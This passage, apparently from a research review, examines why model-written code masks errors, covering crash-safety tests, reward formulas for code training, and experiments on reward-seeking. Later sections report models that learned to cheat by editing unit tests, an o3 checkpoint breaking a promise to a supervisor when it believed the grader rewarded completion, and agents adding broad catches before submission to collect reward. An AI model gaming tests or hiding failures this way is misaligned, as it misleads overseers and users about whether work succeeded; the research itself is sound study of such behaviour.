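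A test program first ran each solution normally, in both modes, and set aside those that didn't work. It then crashed each working solution just before every database statement, file change or email, at up to 40 places per solution, and after each crash ran it again in a fresh process with the same inputs.

When the request didn't mention crashes, 2,049 of 2,400 solutions worked. In 39% of these, at least one crash left the data half-updated, even in the default mode. For the eight tasks meant to finish interrupted work, a second run that failed or repeated the work also counted toward the 39%. The rate varied greatly by type of task.

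| Type of task | Tasks | Working code that was unsafe in the default mode |
|---|---|---|
| Database only | 11 | 8% |
| Database plus an email or file | 8 | 60% |
| Files only | 5 | 68% |

Rolling back a database transaction can't undo a sent email, just as it can't undo a card charge. One typical solution sent an email and then recorded that it had been sent, so a crash between the two steps caused a second email. According to the request, the email service ignores repeats that carry the same key, but the solution never supplied a key.

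The low rate for database-only tasks is mostly due to the library's default mode. Of the database code that looked safe in that mode, 54% left data half-updated in autocommit mode. This share ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 77% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. For the refund task, none of the working solutions was unsafe in the default mode, but 74% were unsafe in autocommit mode.

Reading the code is an unreliable way to find the problem. About 12% of the working database code put its writes inside a `with conn:` block, which looks like a transaction but doesn't open one in autocommit mode. Of that code, 73% was safe only by accident, compared with none of the code that began its own transaction.

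The strictest measure requires a solution to work in both modes and, after any crash, to finish the job exactly once on the second run. Of the working solutions, 60% of Claude Sonnet 5's and 2% of Qwen3-Coder-30B's met it. The average was 33% for the hosted models and 7% for the local ones.

### Why error handlers made little difference

The researchers used two kinds of crash. A "hard" crash ended the process at once. A "soft" crash raised an exception at the point of the write, so the solution's own handlers could catch it. The two kinds led to different verdicts for only five solutions. The verdict depended instead on the order of the writes and whether a transaction grouped them.

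A model could therefore follow every rule in OpenAI's prompt against broad catches and silent defaults and still write the double-refund bug. The `refund` function above doesn't suppress errors. If its second update raises an exception, the exception reaches the caller, but the first update may already be permanent.

Masking can still do harm despite this result. The test program reran every solution, even those that hadn't reported their errors, but a real operator who saw no error would have no reason to rerun the job. Half-finished data could then remain until somebody noticed it.

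### Limits of the crash tests

The 39% figure can't be generalized to all backend code because it depends on the mix of tasks. With only database tasks, it would have been 8%. The 54% figure is stronger evidence that the library protects the code, because it compares each solution with itself, but it also depends on the tasks. On database-only tasks, 70% of the solutions that looked safe were safe by accident, compared with 3% on tasks that also involved an email or file.

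The study had no human baseline, so it can't show that models write worse code than people, who may rely on the same default. Each solution came from a single prompt, without tests or tools. An agent that tested its work might do better, though ordinary tests in the default mode would also miss the double refund. The study covered one language and one database, and it didn't include stronger models such as Claude Opus 5.5. The failure rates are probably too low in one respect, because crashes at other points could have exposed more failures.

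### Asking for crash safety

Mahmud and colleagues wrote three other versions of the requests, each with one added sentence. In the first, they said that the code would run in production. In the second, they asked for data that stays consistent after a crash and code that is safe to run again. In the third, which they used only for database tasks, they said that the connection was in autocommit mode.

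| Sentence added | Local models: unsafe database code in autocommit mode | Hosted models: unsafe database code in autocommit mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 54% |
| Code will run in production | 73% | 43% |
| Code must be crash-safe | 52% | 27% |
| Connection is in autocommit mode | 74% | 25% |

The hosted models wrote safer code when told that the connection was in autocommit mode, while the local ones mostly did not. To check that this wasn't just the effect of an extra sentence in the prompt, the researchers told two of the hosted models that the connection was in the default mode. That lowered the unsafe share by only 5 or 6 points. Naming autocommit instead lowered it by a further 32 points.

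Asking for crash safety helped both groups, but the local models wrote less code that worked at all. If their broken solutions count as failures, their improvement in the default mode shrinks from 14 points to 7, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Repeated work on the second run fell from 18% to 0.3% for the hosted models, but only from 33% to 29% for the local models.

Even a capable model may need to be told both to make its code crash-safe and which mode the database uses. When Google's Gemma 4 was asked only for crash safety, 2% of its working code was unsafe in the default mode, but 51% of its database code was unsafe in autocommit mode. Naming the mode as well reduced that 51% to 2%.

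### Repairing unsafe code

The researchers also asked all ten models to repair 265 unsafe solutions written by the local models. Every repair request included the crash-safety requirement and a statement that testing had found a failure. Generic feedback included nothing else. Static feedback added the findings of a simple code check, such as a `commit()` inside a loop, and runtime feedback added a description of the crash that had caused the failure. A repair counted as successful only if it met the strictest measure.

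| Model making the repair | Generic | Static | Runtime | After a second attempt (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 96% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95% | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85% | 88% | 89% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 48% | 52% | 51% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 38% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 3% | 8% | 1% | 8% |

Details of the failure added surprisingly little. Across all ten models, runtime feedback improved on generic feedback by 3.2 points and static feedback by 4.9. The hosted models could evidently write crash-safe code but had to be asked for it. They also did better at repairing a faulty solution (87% to 97%) than at writing a new one from the crash-safety prompt (59% to 81%). The researchers didn't test what a repair pass does to code that was already safe.

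### Models writing Erlang and Elixir

Erlang's supervisors wouldn't prevent the double refund, just as they don't prevent a double card charge. It would still be useful to know whether models can design programs around supervisors, but most of the available evidence concerns smaller skills.

Elixir is a newer language that runs on Erlang's runtime system and uses the same kind of processes. *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on 3,920 self-contained problems in 20 languages. Of the Elixir problems, 97.5% were solved by at least one model, the highest share for any language. Claude Opus 4 solved 80.3% of the Elixir problems and 40.3% of the Python problems on its first attempt.

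Elixir's creator, José Valim, credits the language for its lead. Dashbit's *Why Elixir is the best language for AI* argues that values that never change make code easier to follow, and that years of stability have kept the training examples correct. Those features may help, but much of the lead probably comes from how Chou and colleagues built the benchmark. They translated the Elixir problems from Python, then used a fairly weak model to remove easy ones. They acknowledge that this model was poor at less common languages, so it probably left many easy problems in. In a smaller version of the benchmark, which dropped problems that most models had solved, Opus 4 scored 65.6% in Elixir and 64.5% on average across all languages.

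Scores on whole projects are more relevant. *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) asked models to resolve real issues in existing software and graded each change with tests that the original code failed.

| Model | Erlang (12 tasks) | Elixir (23 tasks) | All 13 languages (202 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 75.4% | 81.5% |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 100% | 81.2% | 78.4% |
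| GPT 5.6 Sol | 86.1% | 72.5% | 75.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3% | 53.6% | 63.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 58.3% | 30.4% | 42.7% |

Erlang had the highest average score of the 13 languages across the nine models tested, and Elixir had the third lowest. Since the two languages share a runtime and a style of design, the gap probably comes from differences between the tasks. An automated rating classed 16 of the 23 Elixir tasks as hard, but only 6 of the 12 Erlang tasks. With so few Erlang tasks, each one also counts for more than eight percentage points of the score.

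One Erlang task involves the kind of design that Armstrong recommended. Several processes used a lock to avoid refreshing the same short-lived passwords at once. The models had to replace it with a `gen_server`, OTP's ready-made server process, that would hold and refresh the passwords. Opus 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol passed this task on all three attempts. A thorough test of fault tolerance would also kill the new process during a refresh, then check that its supervisor restarted it and that other processes could get a valid password. The benchmark's grading has no such step unless a project's own tests include one. No published test seems to do this systematically for model-written Erlang or Elixir.

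Programmers' accounts are mixed. On the Elixir Forum, John-BoothIQ reported that, over 150,000 lines of Elixir produced with AI, the models were "great at Elixir" but defaulted to defensive code and failed to account for processes starting and stopping independently. Another user replied that Opus 4.5 had fixed several intermittent failures in tests that ran concurrently. A third developer, in *150,000 Lines of Vibe Coded Elixir*, has the model write only a function that handles one message, while a framework supplies the processes and supervisors around it. This resembles Armstrong's division of labour between experts and less experienced programmers.

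## Do training rewards punish crashes more than wrong output?

Several published rewards, most of them from 2022 to 2024, score a program that stops with a runtime error lower than one that finishes with a wrong answer. More recent rewards mostly treat the two as equal failures. Equal scoring can still favour masking errors, because a made-up value sometimes passes a test, while an exception passes only if the test expects one.

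### The four-tier reward

In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the reward formula that later papers copied. They trained a small model to solve problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises that includes competition problems. They ran each program the model wrote against the problem's unit tests and gave it one of four rewards.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Compile error | −1.0 |
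| Runtime error | −0.6 |
| Runs, but fails at least one test | −0.3 |
| Passes every test | +1.0 |

The penalty for a runtime error, which here amounts to a crash, is 0.6, twice the 0.3 penalty for finishing with a wrong answer. Le and colleagues set these values heuristically, so the gap of 0.3 is not an estimate of how much worse a crash is. They also score each program relative to a baseline program for the same problem. If the baseline crashed, a program with wrong output scores 0.3 higher, and training makes it more likely even though it doesn't solve the problem.

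*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) reused the four reward values. It added a bonus for code whose structure resembles a reference solution and a penalty if the trained model drifts too far from the original.

*RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) kept the same values for passes, failed tests and runtime errors, and added a penalty of 0.3. For most types of exception, this penalty falls only on the line that raised the error, on the grounds that fixing that line will stop the error recurring. That is reasonable for a misspelt variable, but an exception is often raised away from the fault. When the shop's plain `price` function looks up the deleted product 904, Python raises a `TypeError` at the `return` line. The added penalty would fall there even if the bug were in a caller that passed the wrong product number. If `price`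 had an explicit check with a `raise` statement, the penalty would presumably fall on the `raise`.

*Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the four values to programs in eight languages. The Chinese company Meituan uses the paper's sandbox for large-scale training, but it may use different values, since users can set their own.

Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *MA-RLHF*, kept −1.0 for compile errors and −0.6 for runtime errors, but wanted a program that passes some of its tests to earn more than one that passes none. For those outcomes they used a formula from Liu and colleagues:

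reward = −0.3 + 1.3 × (tests passed / all tests)

These papers trained models far weaker than today's and are best read as history, but the idea still appears in new work. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) uses a tiered reward with no negative values.

| Stage the program reaches | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | 0 |
| Valid syntax | 0.2 |
| Runs without a runtime error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything at all | 0.6 |
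| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

A program that crashes gets 0.2 on this scale. The same program gets at least 0.6 if its author wraps everything in a broad exception handler that prints 0. This score makes up 60% of the total reward, and the rest comes from a security scanner.

### Why researchers pay for partial success

Partial credit is useful when a model rarely writes a correct program. The best model that Le and colleagues trained solved only slightly more than 2% of the APPS problems on its first attempt. If only complete success is rewarded, nearly every program from such a model gets the same score, which leaves training with little basis for reinforcing one program over another.

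The problem is easy to quantify for the many current methods that generate a group of programs for each problem and compare each program with the group's average. If all the programs pass or all of them fail, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that group. When each program passes with probability q, the chance of this happening in a group of G programs is

q^G + (1 − q)^G

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) calculates the chance that all eight attempts in a group fail. It is 43% when the pass rate is 10% and 66% when the pass rate is 5%. At a pass rate of 2%, it would be 85%.

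Sijwali and Saha faced this problem with APPS-style exercises. One model they tried wrote valid Python 83% of the time but passed every test only 14% of the time. About 60% of the failures were wrong output, and about 25% were programs that printed nothing, often because the model wrote code that computed a value but didn't print it. Adding a `print` is a small fix, but under an all-or-nothing reward such a program scores the same as one with a syntax error. The reward ladder instead gives credit for each step toward a correct program.

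The evidence that this reward works is slight. On 20 test prompts, the best trained model wrote valid syntax 60% of the time, up from 45% before training. It passed at least one test on only one prompt, compared with none for the untrained model. Two other training runs ended with fewer valid programs than they started with. No experiment compared this reward with an all-or-nothing one.

Crashes made up only about 5% of the failures, so the crash penalty contributed little to the benefit that is meant to justify the ladder. A program that crashes is also often no further from being correct than one that prints a wrong answer, although the ladder assumes it is. A misspelt variable can crash a program and take one keystroke to fix, while a program with the wrong algorithm may run without crashing and need a complete rewrite.

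### Binary and pass-rate rewards

A binary reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A pass-rate reward is the fraction of tests passed. Neither has a separate value for runtime errors, so an exception on one test lowers the reward as much as a wrong answer on it would.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards directly in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on contest-style problems, using a group of 16 programs per problem and changing only the reward. Their main training method was GRPO. For one model they repeated the comparison with RLOO, which measures each program against the average of the others in its group but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the spread of the group's scores.

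| Model and method | One attempt, binary | One attempt, pass-rate | Best of 16, binary | Best of 16, pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

The figures are the percentages of new problems that the trained model solved in a single attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts. With one attempt, the two rewards were nearly tied, except on Qwen3-4B, where the binary reward did better. With 16 attempts, the binary reward was always ahead, by about two points. In the first row's setting, the pass-rate reward helped early in training, but the advantage faded. Giving harder tests more weight did not help, and neither did switching to a binary reward after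 a third of the training.

The pass-rate reward gave the models more varied scores to learn from, but Li and colleagues found that the scores often favoured the wrong programs. On one problem, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, while a program with a better approach and a small logical error passed fewer, so training favoured the brute-force program. Among 392 problems for which no program in the group was fully correct, the reward reinforced a program with an unhelpful approach and penalised one that was close to a solution in 57% of cases. Another language model judged which programs were close, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

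The experiment had no separate penalty for crashes, but the same objection applies to such a penalty. Partial credit helps only if higher-scoring programs are closer to correct, and whether a program raised an exception is a poor indicator of how close it is.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, gives its coding agent a reward of 1 if all the tests pass at the end of a task and 0 otherwise, with nothing for intermediate steps. *Li²SAO* (2026) uses the same rule for repairs to existing software, where the repaired code must pass the tests that the original failed and still pass those that the original passed. The training excludes attempts that fail because the sandbox did not start, but it still penalizes crashes in the model's own code.

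Some recent models are still trained with partial credit. According to Li and colleagues, the Chinese company Xiaomi trained its MiMo model (2025) with a reward that weights tests by difficulty. Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI further trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Their reward is the fraction of requested checks that the code passes, but it drops to zero if the code breaks any existing test. For example, code that passes 3 of 12 checks gets 0.25, but code that passes all 12 and breaks one existing test gets zero. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, where its score rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. They did not train a second copy with a binary reward, so the result doesn't contradict the comparison on smaller models.

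None of these rules gives runtime errors a separate reward value. If Karpathy's complaint is about an explicit extra penalty for exceptions, it applies much better to the older papers than to these rules.

### Why masking is never worse

Removing the extra penalty for crashes does not remove the incentive to avoid them. Suppose a model writes two versions of a program that behave identically until an exception occurs on one test. One version lets the exception through, while the other catches it and returns a default value. No test expects an exception.

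The version that raises the exception is certain to fail that test, while the version that masks it passes with probability q, the chance that the default is the expected answer. If both versions pass all the other tests, a binary reward gives 0 for raising and an average of q for masking. Masking therefore has a higher expected reward whenever the default could be right, and the same reward otherwise.

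Under the four-tier reward, masking earns +1.0 with probability q and −0.3 otherwise, so its average reward is

q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × (−0.3) = −0.3 + 1.3q

If q is 0.1, masking earns −0.17 and raising earns −0.6. Even if the default is never right, masking earns −0.3, which is still better than raising.

The gap can be much larger when the reward also counts the tests passed. Suppose the shop has ten tests, nine for ordinary products and one for the deleted product 904, where the correct result is `None`. Both functions pass the first nine and fail the last, where `price` raises a `TypeError` and `price_or_zero` returns 0. Under the formula in Chai and colleagues, `price_or_zero` earns −0.3 + 1.3 × 0.9 = 0.87, while `price` earns −0.6 if a runtime error on any one test means the whole program is labeled a runtime error. If the exception counted only as one failed test, both would earn 0.87.

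The table shows the average rewards for a program that passes nine of ten tests and encounters an error on the tenth. The last three rows are calculated on the assumption that one runtime error determines the label for the whole program.

| Reward | Raises the exception | Masks it, q = 0 | Masks it, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Pass-rate | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| Four tiers | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.17 |
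| Chai and colleagues | −0.6 | 0.87 | 0.883 |
| Sijwali and Saha | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.964 |

Comparing programs within a group can magnify a small gap in reward. For example, a developer might combine the four-tier values with GRPO and get a group of eight wrong programs, four that crash and four that print a wrong answer. The average reward is −0.45, and every program is 0.15 away from it. Dividing by the spread, also 0.15, gives the crashing programs −1 and the others +1. A group with four correct and four incorrect programs would get the same scores under a binary reward, so training would push the model towards finishing without an exception as hard as it normally pushes towards a correct answer. With a binary reward, the group of eight wrong programs would have no effect.

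The value of q depends on the tests. If the query has a misspelt table name and the test expects a price of 25, `price_or_zero` always fails the test, so q is 0. In a contest problem about counting the ways to do something, 0 may well be the right answer for some inputs. If a test checks only that the function returns a number, q is 1.

The reward is also 1 when code swallows an error in a step that the tests don't examine. Suppose the shop's order function saves an order and then emails a receipt, and the sandbox has no mail server. A test that checks only the saved order will pass if a handler catches the email exception and fail otherwise. Catching the exception may be good design, since a failed receipt shouldn't cancel a sale. But a handler that queues the receipt for another attempt gets the same reward as one that silently discards it.

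The argument compares only masking an error with raising it. A correct program scores higher than either, so the incentive matters only where the model can't reliably write one. When q is 0, a binary reward gives masking and raising the same score, so it pushes the model toward neither. The formulas alone can't establish whether models have learned to mask errors because of this incentive.

### When raising an exception pays

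A test that expects an exception reverses the result. The one below uses pytest, a common Python testing tool, and passes only if looking up the deleted product raises a `LookupError`.

```python
def test_deleted_product():
    with pytest.raises(LookupError):
        price(904)
```

`price_or_zero` will fail this test. The plain `price` will fail too, because it raises a `TypeError` by accident. Only a version that checks for the missing product and raises the specified exception will pass.

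Tests that expect an exception don't have to be common for raising one to earn more than masking the error. Suppose each problem has one test that reaches the error, and in a share p of problems that test expects the exception. Under a binary reward, a program that raises the right exception earns p on average, and one that masks the error earns (1 − p) × q. If q is 0.1, raising earns more once p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Under the four-tier reward, p has to reach about 25% because of the extra penalty on crashes.

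Raising an exception can also earn more reward when the model runs its own code before submitting it. The agents in *Rufus-Air* make tens to hundreds of tool calls per task, including test runs. If the model misspells the table name, it can fix the plain `price` at once from the error message, but it may not notice the 0 from `price_or_zero`. Suppose the model repairs 80% of the bugs that raise an exception but only 30% of those it has masked, and q is again 0.1. The code then passes 80% of the time if the exception is left visible, against 37% if it is masked (30% plus a tenth of the remaining 70%). These repair rates are invented, but masking would pass less often with any large difference between them.

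A visible error helps the model only while it is still working. An agent could leave exceptions alone during development, fix the ones it sees, and add a broad catch just before it submits. It would get the error messages and still collect q on any bug it missed. The incentive to do this is strongest when the agent can't see the grading tests. Mehta and colleagues hide those tests so that the model has to decide what to check, which also means it can't know which inputs will cause trouble.

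Their rule about existing tests also gives the model an incentive to keep old defaults, even though the rule treats an exception and a wrong value alike. Suppose the model replaces `item.get("price", 0)` with `item["price"]` in the shop's `order_total` function, so that a missing price raises an exception. If any existing test includes an item without a price, that test fails and the reward drops to zero.

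### One mistake, different languages

A tiered reward also depends on how the programming language handles mistakes. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) covers 86,726 compile and runtime errors in C++, Java, C and Rust programs written by language models. It excludes interpreted languages, such as Python, partly because the error categories don't match. For example, an undeclared variable stops a compiled program from being built, but in an interpreted language it causes an error only at runtime. Under the four-tier reward, the same mistake therefore scores −1.0 in Java and −0.6 in Python. In Python, a broad catch around the faulty line can hide the mistake and raise the score to −0.3 or better. A catch can't do this in Java, because the program never starts.

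Other mistakes produce an exception in one language and a wrong value in another. If an item in an order has no price, Python's `item["price"]` raises a `KeyError`. In JavaScript, `item.price` gives `undefined`, multiplying it by a quantity gives "not a number", and the program keeps running. Both languages are among the eight that Dou and colleagues scored with the same four values. The Python program would get −0.6 and the JavaScript program −0.3 for the same mistake.

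Reading input works similarly. If a Java program tries to read a whole number with the standard `Scanner` and the input is a word, it raises an exception. In C++, the standard `cin` stores 0, and the program continues unless it checks for the failure. The C++ program in effect masks the error without anyone writing a handler, and it may pass the test.

A sample of runtime errors that Nogueira and colleagues labelled by hand suggests how much the programming language affects whether a mistake causes a crash. Of 75 errors in Rust, 29 came from numbers that grew too large for their type and 28 from wrong assumptions about the input. Of 75 in C++, 5 and 4 did. The models also had about twice as many runtime errors in Rust overall, so both types were more common there in number as well as in share. But the models may not have made more of the underlying mistakes in Rust. Rust can stop a program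 when a number overflows. It reports a failed conversion as an error value, which programs often pass to `unwrap()`, the call behind Cloudflare's outage, and `unwrap()` then stops the program. C++ usually continues with whatever number results.

Because of these differences, a model can gain more by masking errors in Python and Java, where many mistakes raise an exception that a handler can catch, than in C++, where the same mistakes often raise no exception. This would not directly teach a model to prefer C++, because training usually compares programs for the same problem in the same language.

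## Do training rewards cause models to hide errors?

Under the code rewards in common use, masking an error earns at least as much reward as raising it, unless a test expects the exception. Training on these rewards could therefore teach models to mask errors, but models may already have learned to do so from human code, or may do so because they see too little of the program. Testing whether the reward is the cause requires changing it and checking whether the masking changes too. No published experiment seems to have done this for error handling in code.

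### The Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis

*AIRA* proposes that human raters reward programs for running to completion. This is the best-known causal claim, and Parris calls it the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis. Over many rounds of training, such ratings would favour code that looks correct under the conditions evaluators are likely to try. Parris expects this to produce five habits: swallowed exceptions, degraded results with no warning, optimistic return values, broad catches, and tests that cover only successful runs.

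Unlike the incentive that automated tests create, this mechanism depends mainly on human ratings, so it could favour hiding errors even when the default value can never pass a test.

Parris's matched comparison supports the hypothesis mainly for swallowed exceptions. It can't show which stage of training produced the difference, because it covered only code from finished products, whose models had been through every stage. Parris calls the study observational and lists as future work "a controlled base-vs-RLHF model comparison", which would compare models that have had only pretraining with models also trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

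Parris also asked a language model, MiniMax M2, to audit code with the same checks as his scanner. The scanner reported seven failed checks in one file and eight in another, but the model marked all fifteen as passes. In a third file, it agreed with the scanner on five of seven failures. If developers used a judge like this in training, masking would often go unpunished. But the three files came from a single system, and some of the scanner's findings may have been false alarms. The audit also tested whether the model notices bad handlers, which doesn't show whether it prefers to write them.

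### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

The closest causal evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. It tested whether models adapt their behaviour to what they believe is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores their output. This is hard to test when the grader rewards what the user wants, because following either one leads to the same code, so the researchers made the two conflict.

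The researchers had a language model write thousands of invented documents, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts. In one set, the grader gives higher scores to code that catches errors and returns a fallback, while users prefer code that fails fast. The other set reverses these preferences. They trained one copy of a model on each set, using about 9,200 documents per copy, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. The task prompts did not mention the preferences, because a capable model might recognise a prompt that did as a test.

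An earlier design failed because it described only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a fictional EU law required a certain coding style, and concluded that the leadership must want that style too. Giving the two parties opposite preferences rules out this inference.

Error handling was one of three coding features in the study, along with the choice between single and double quotation marks and the choice between an explicit loop and a one-line "comprehension" for building a list. The "defensive" option for error handling was to catch specific exceptions and return a fallback, which usually masks the error. The fail-fast option was to use an assertion or raise an exception. Højmark and colleagues treated all three features as matters of style with no correct answer. That is true of quotation marks, but error handling can produce wrong results,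 such as a checkout that returns a price of 0.

The study measures how far behaviour shifts towards the grader's preference. For error handling, with users as the opposing party, the formula is

gap = logit R(grader prefers fallbacks, users prefer fail-fast) − logit R(grader prefers fail-fast, users prefer fallbacks)

R is the share of programs that use the defensive option, and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Suppose 60% of programs use fallbacks when the model believes the grader prefers them, and 20% do when it believes users prefer them. The odds are 1.5 and 0.25, so the gap is ln 6, or 1.79. A rise from 2% to 10% gives a similar gap of 1.69, although the rise is only eight percentage points. Log-odds let researchers compare features whose usual rates are very different. The researchers in effect add one imaginary program with the defensive option and one without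 it to the count, to avoid infinite values when a rate is 0% or 100%.

### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The opposing parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pairing, feature and direction, and tested each copy on 14 sets of tasks.

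The average gap in the grader's favour, across the three features and all the tasks, grew during training. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first, for all 14 sets and for the four the researchers used throughout the study.

| Tasks | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 sets | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
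| Short Python tasks | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Coding that requires breaking a promise | over 99.9% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 17% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| Programming exercises for an agent | 66% | 81% | 60% |

Evidence for the increase is weakest in the last row, the closest of the four to ordinary programming work. The gaps changed comparatively little when two parties other than the grader disagreed.

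Later checkpoints also mentioned the invented documents more often in their reasoning, which might have produced the trend, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the programs for which the model had correctly recalled a preference. The probability of an increase stayed at 99.7% or higher against all three opponents. However, this is limited evidence, because on each of the ten sets not listed individually above, the check kept at most 1.1% of the first checkpoint's programs.

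Another experiment tested behavior closer to concealing a failure. In some documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted the model to admit honestly when it could not be done. In others, these preferences were reversed. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for the task. The last checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the first checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Beliefs about the grader thus affected the last checkpoint's behavior much more than the first's, though the experiment concerned an agent's own conduct and not how its programs handle errors.

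### Results for error handling alone

The o3 results average the three features, so error handling may have followed the trend more weakly than the other two. Højmark and colleagues show error handling separately for two other models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on the short Python tasks.

Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had further trained both models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks scored by unit tests, and both learned to cheat by editing the tests. Afterwards, beliefs about the grader affected error handling more in both models, as they did the other two features. For list comprehensions, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

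This is causal evidence that a model's beliefs about its grader can change how often it writes fallbacks. It also suggests that reinforcement learning can strengthen the effect. But both models had been rewarded for cheating, so the result may not apply to training in which the tests are secure. The effect was also absent on the promise-breaking tasks, where Kimi K2.5 almost never used `try` and `except`, whichever documents it had read.

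One of the study's checks tests more directly whether training increases masking. Before adding any invented documents, the researchers measured how often the o3 checkpoints used `try` and `except` instead of assertions on the short Python tasks. All four checkpoints had similar rates, near one end of the scale. If reinforcement learning had been teaching o3 to catch more errors, the rate should have risen across checkpoints, unless it was already near its ceiling at the first one. This is only mild evidence against the hypothesis, because little can go wrong in tasks such as picking out the names that begin with "A".

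Grader-following can explain masking only if a model also believes that its real grader prefers masked errors. The researchers supplied that belief through documents and did not measure what models believe without them. A model might have learned this belief from complaints such as Karpathy's, but that is speculation.

A reward can also lead a model to mask errors even if the model has no beliefs about the grader. If programs with fallbacks score higher, training makes such programs more likely. The study did not test this simpler mechanism, so even a negative result would not have ruled out the reward as a cause.

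### Other possible causes

The habit could instead come from human code, since a base model could learn the broad catches that Improta and colleagues found there. Tutorials may be an especially bad influence, because their short examples often catch an exception and print a message just to show how a handler works. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of quality problems in training data and generated code, gives the example of `urllib2`, an obsolete Python library that appears in both. Error-handling habits could spread in the same way. Average human code wouldn't explain why AI-written files swallow more exceptions than human ones, but a training set with many tutorials might.

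Another possibility is that the model is given too little of the program. If it's given only the shop's `order_total` function, and nothing there shows that every order has items, then defaulting to an empty list is a reasonable precaution that a person might also take.

Long agent sessions may make the problem worse. In *The Coming Loop*, Ronacher (2026), who created the web framework Flask, describes systems that keep sending an agent back to a task after it would normally have stopped. He argues that models respond to a local failure by adding a local defence, and that these loops amplify this behaviour. In the shop, an agent might find an item without a price and add a default of 0. When the invoice code later fails on a total of 0, the agent might change the code to skip such orders. Each repair removes the visible error, but the cause of the missing price remains, and the shop now sends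 goods without an invoice.

Ronacher would prefer to make it impossible to save an item without a price. He writes that models try to handle such errors even when the code already rules them out. If that is typical, showing models more of the program won't stop this. He also thinks that long unattended sessions in June 2026 produced worse code than people and models wrote together the previous autumn. His post contains no counts, and repeated repairs don't explain why an agent adds a default instead of looking for the cause. They may only make a habit that began elsewhere more frequent.

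These explanations make different predictions:

| Suspected cause | What we should see if it matters |
|---|---|
| Rewards from automated tests | Masking increases during reinforcement learning and falls when training includes exception tests |
| Human ratings | Masking increases after training on ratings, even with defaults that could never pass a test |
| Human code and tutorials | The base model already masks errors about as often as the finished one |
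| A limited view of the program | The same model masks less when it can see the callers and data definitions |
| Repeated local repairs | The first draft has few handlers, and each round adds more |

More than one of these may be true. Researchers could test the last two on an already trained model, by giving it more context or by counting the error handlers in its code after each round of a long session.

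### The missing experiment

Researchers could isolate the effect of the reward by training copies of one base model on the same problems for the same number of steps, changing only the reward. One copy could have a binary reward, another the four-tier reward, a third a binary reward with exception tests, and a fourth human ratings. A fifth would get no reinforcement learning. If the binary-reward copy masked more errors than the copy without reinforcement learning, ordinary test rewards would be a cause. Any further masking under the four-tier reward would be due to its extra penalty for crashes.

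The researchers would then have every copy write new programs, and would themselves cause faults outside the code, for example by dropping the database connection or deleting a record. A more skilful copy couldn't avoid these faults by making fewer mistakes. The researchers would count how often a program returns a wrong value without any sign of an error. With about 290 programs per copy, they would detect a rise from 20% to 30% about four times in five. They would also need several training runs for each reward, because two runs with the same reward can differ by chance.

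The training is affordable, at least for small models. Li and colleagues' comparison of binary and pass-rate rewards already used this design, and researchers could repeat it to measure masking.

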